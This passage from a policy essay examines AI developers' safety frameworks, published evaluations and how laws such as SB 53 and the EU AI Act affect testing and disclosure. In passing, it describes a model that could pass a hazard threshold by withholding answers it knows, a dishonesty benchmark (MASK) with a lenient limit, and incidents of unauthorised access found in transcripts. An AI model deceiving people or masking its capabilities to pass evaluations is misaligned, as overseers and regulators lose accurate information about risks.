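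Short and Toffel measured disclosure, so their result does not show that immunity led companies to audit more. A facility might have reported a violation that it would have found anyway. Companies that already had good compliance staff may also have been more willing to use the programme. Still, the result supports combining leniency with inspections. An AI developer has little reason to report a dangerous finding in return for a lower fine if it expects nobody else to discover it.

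### What AI developers promised and tested

AI developers' published policies give only indirect evidence of testing. Sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eleven of the policies covered biological or chemical weapons, but only six covered AI that automates AI research. Nine specified when or how often the developer would run evaluations. Seven included a commitment to test in a way that would not underestimate the model's abilities.

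Some developers also published test results. Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered biology questions. At about the same time, OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before the company added safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

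Other developers published much less. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In its July 2025 safety index, the institute had found substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism at only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Meta was not one of them, although it had already published a policy covering both dangers. The index relied largely on what companies disclosed, so a low score could mean that a company had tested little or that it had kept its results private.

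Even a precise threshold may not measure a dangerous capability. According to the institute's comparison, xAI's policy required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model that knew the answers but usually refused to give them could meet that limit. The policy also required a model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK to be below 50%, which is a low bar for a system that people are supposed to trust.

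The timing makes it hard to attribute these policies to the new laws. The EU's duty to evaluate the riskiest models began to apply in August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Of the policies the institute compared, those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came out before August 2025, and those from Google DeepMind and xAI came out between then and the end of September. Companies may have acted because they expected regulation, but they also had the Seoul pledge to keep, and customers and critics to satisfy.

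Disclosure continued to grow in 2026, at least at Anthropic, but METR had begun reviewing the company's risk reports before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic searched its transcripts for unauthorised access because it had discovered incidents, and no law required the search.

Nobody can yet reliably count the tests run before and after the new duties took effect. Developers still choose much of what they publish. California's first public summary, due in January 2027, will cover incidents, so it may reveal little about tests that found nothing or that developers never ran. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They also treat basic questions, such as how detailed a developer's framework should be, as choices for the state to make as it implements the law.

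Even a complete count of tests would be hard to interpret. The leading developers sell in both Europe and California, so no similar group was exempt from the new duties. Their models also became much better at hacking and research over the same months, which gave developers their own reasons to test. The number of tests is also a poor measure of how much anyone learned, because a developer can repeat tests on which its models already score near the maximum.

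The new laws could also lead developers to promise less, since SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks and so gives them a reason to write less demanding ones. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it cited competition, and the timing alone does not show that SB 53 played any part. A legislature could remove the incentive by requiring every developer's framework to include a minimum set of tests.
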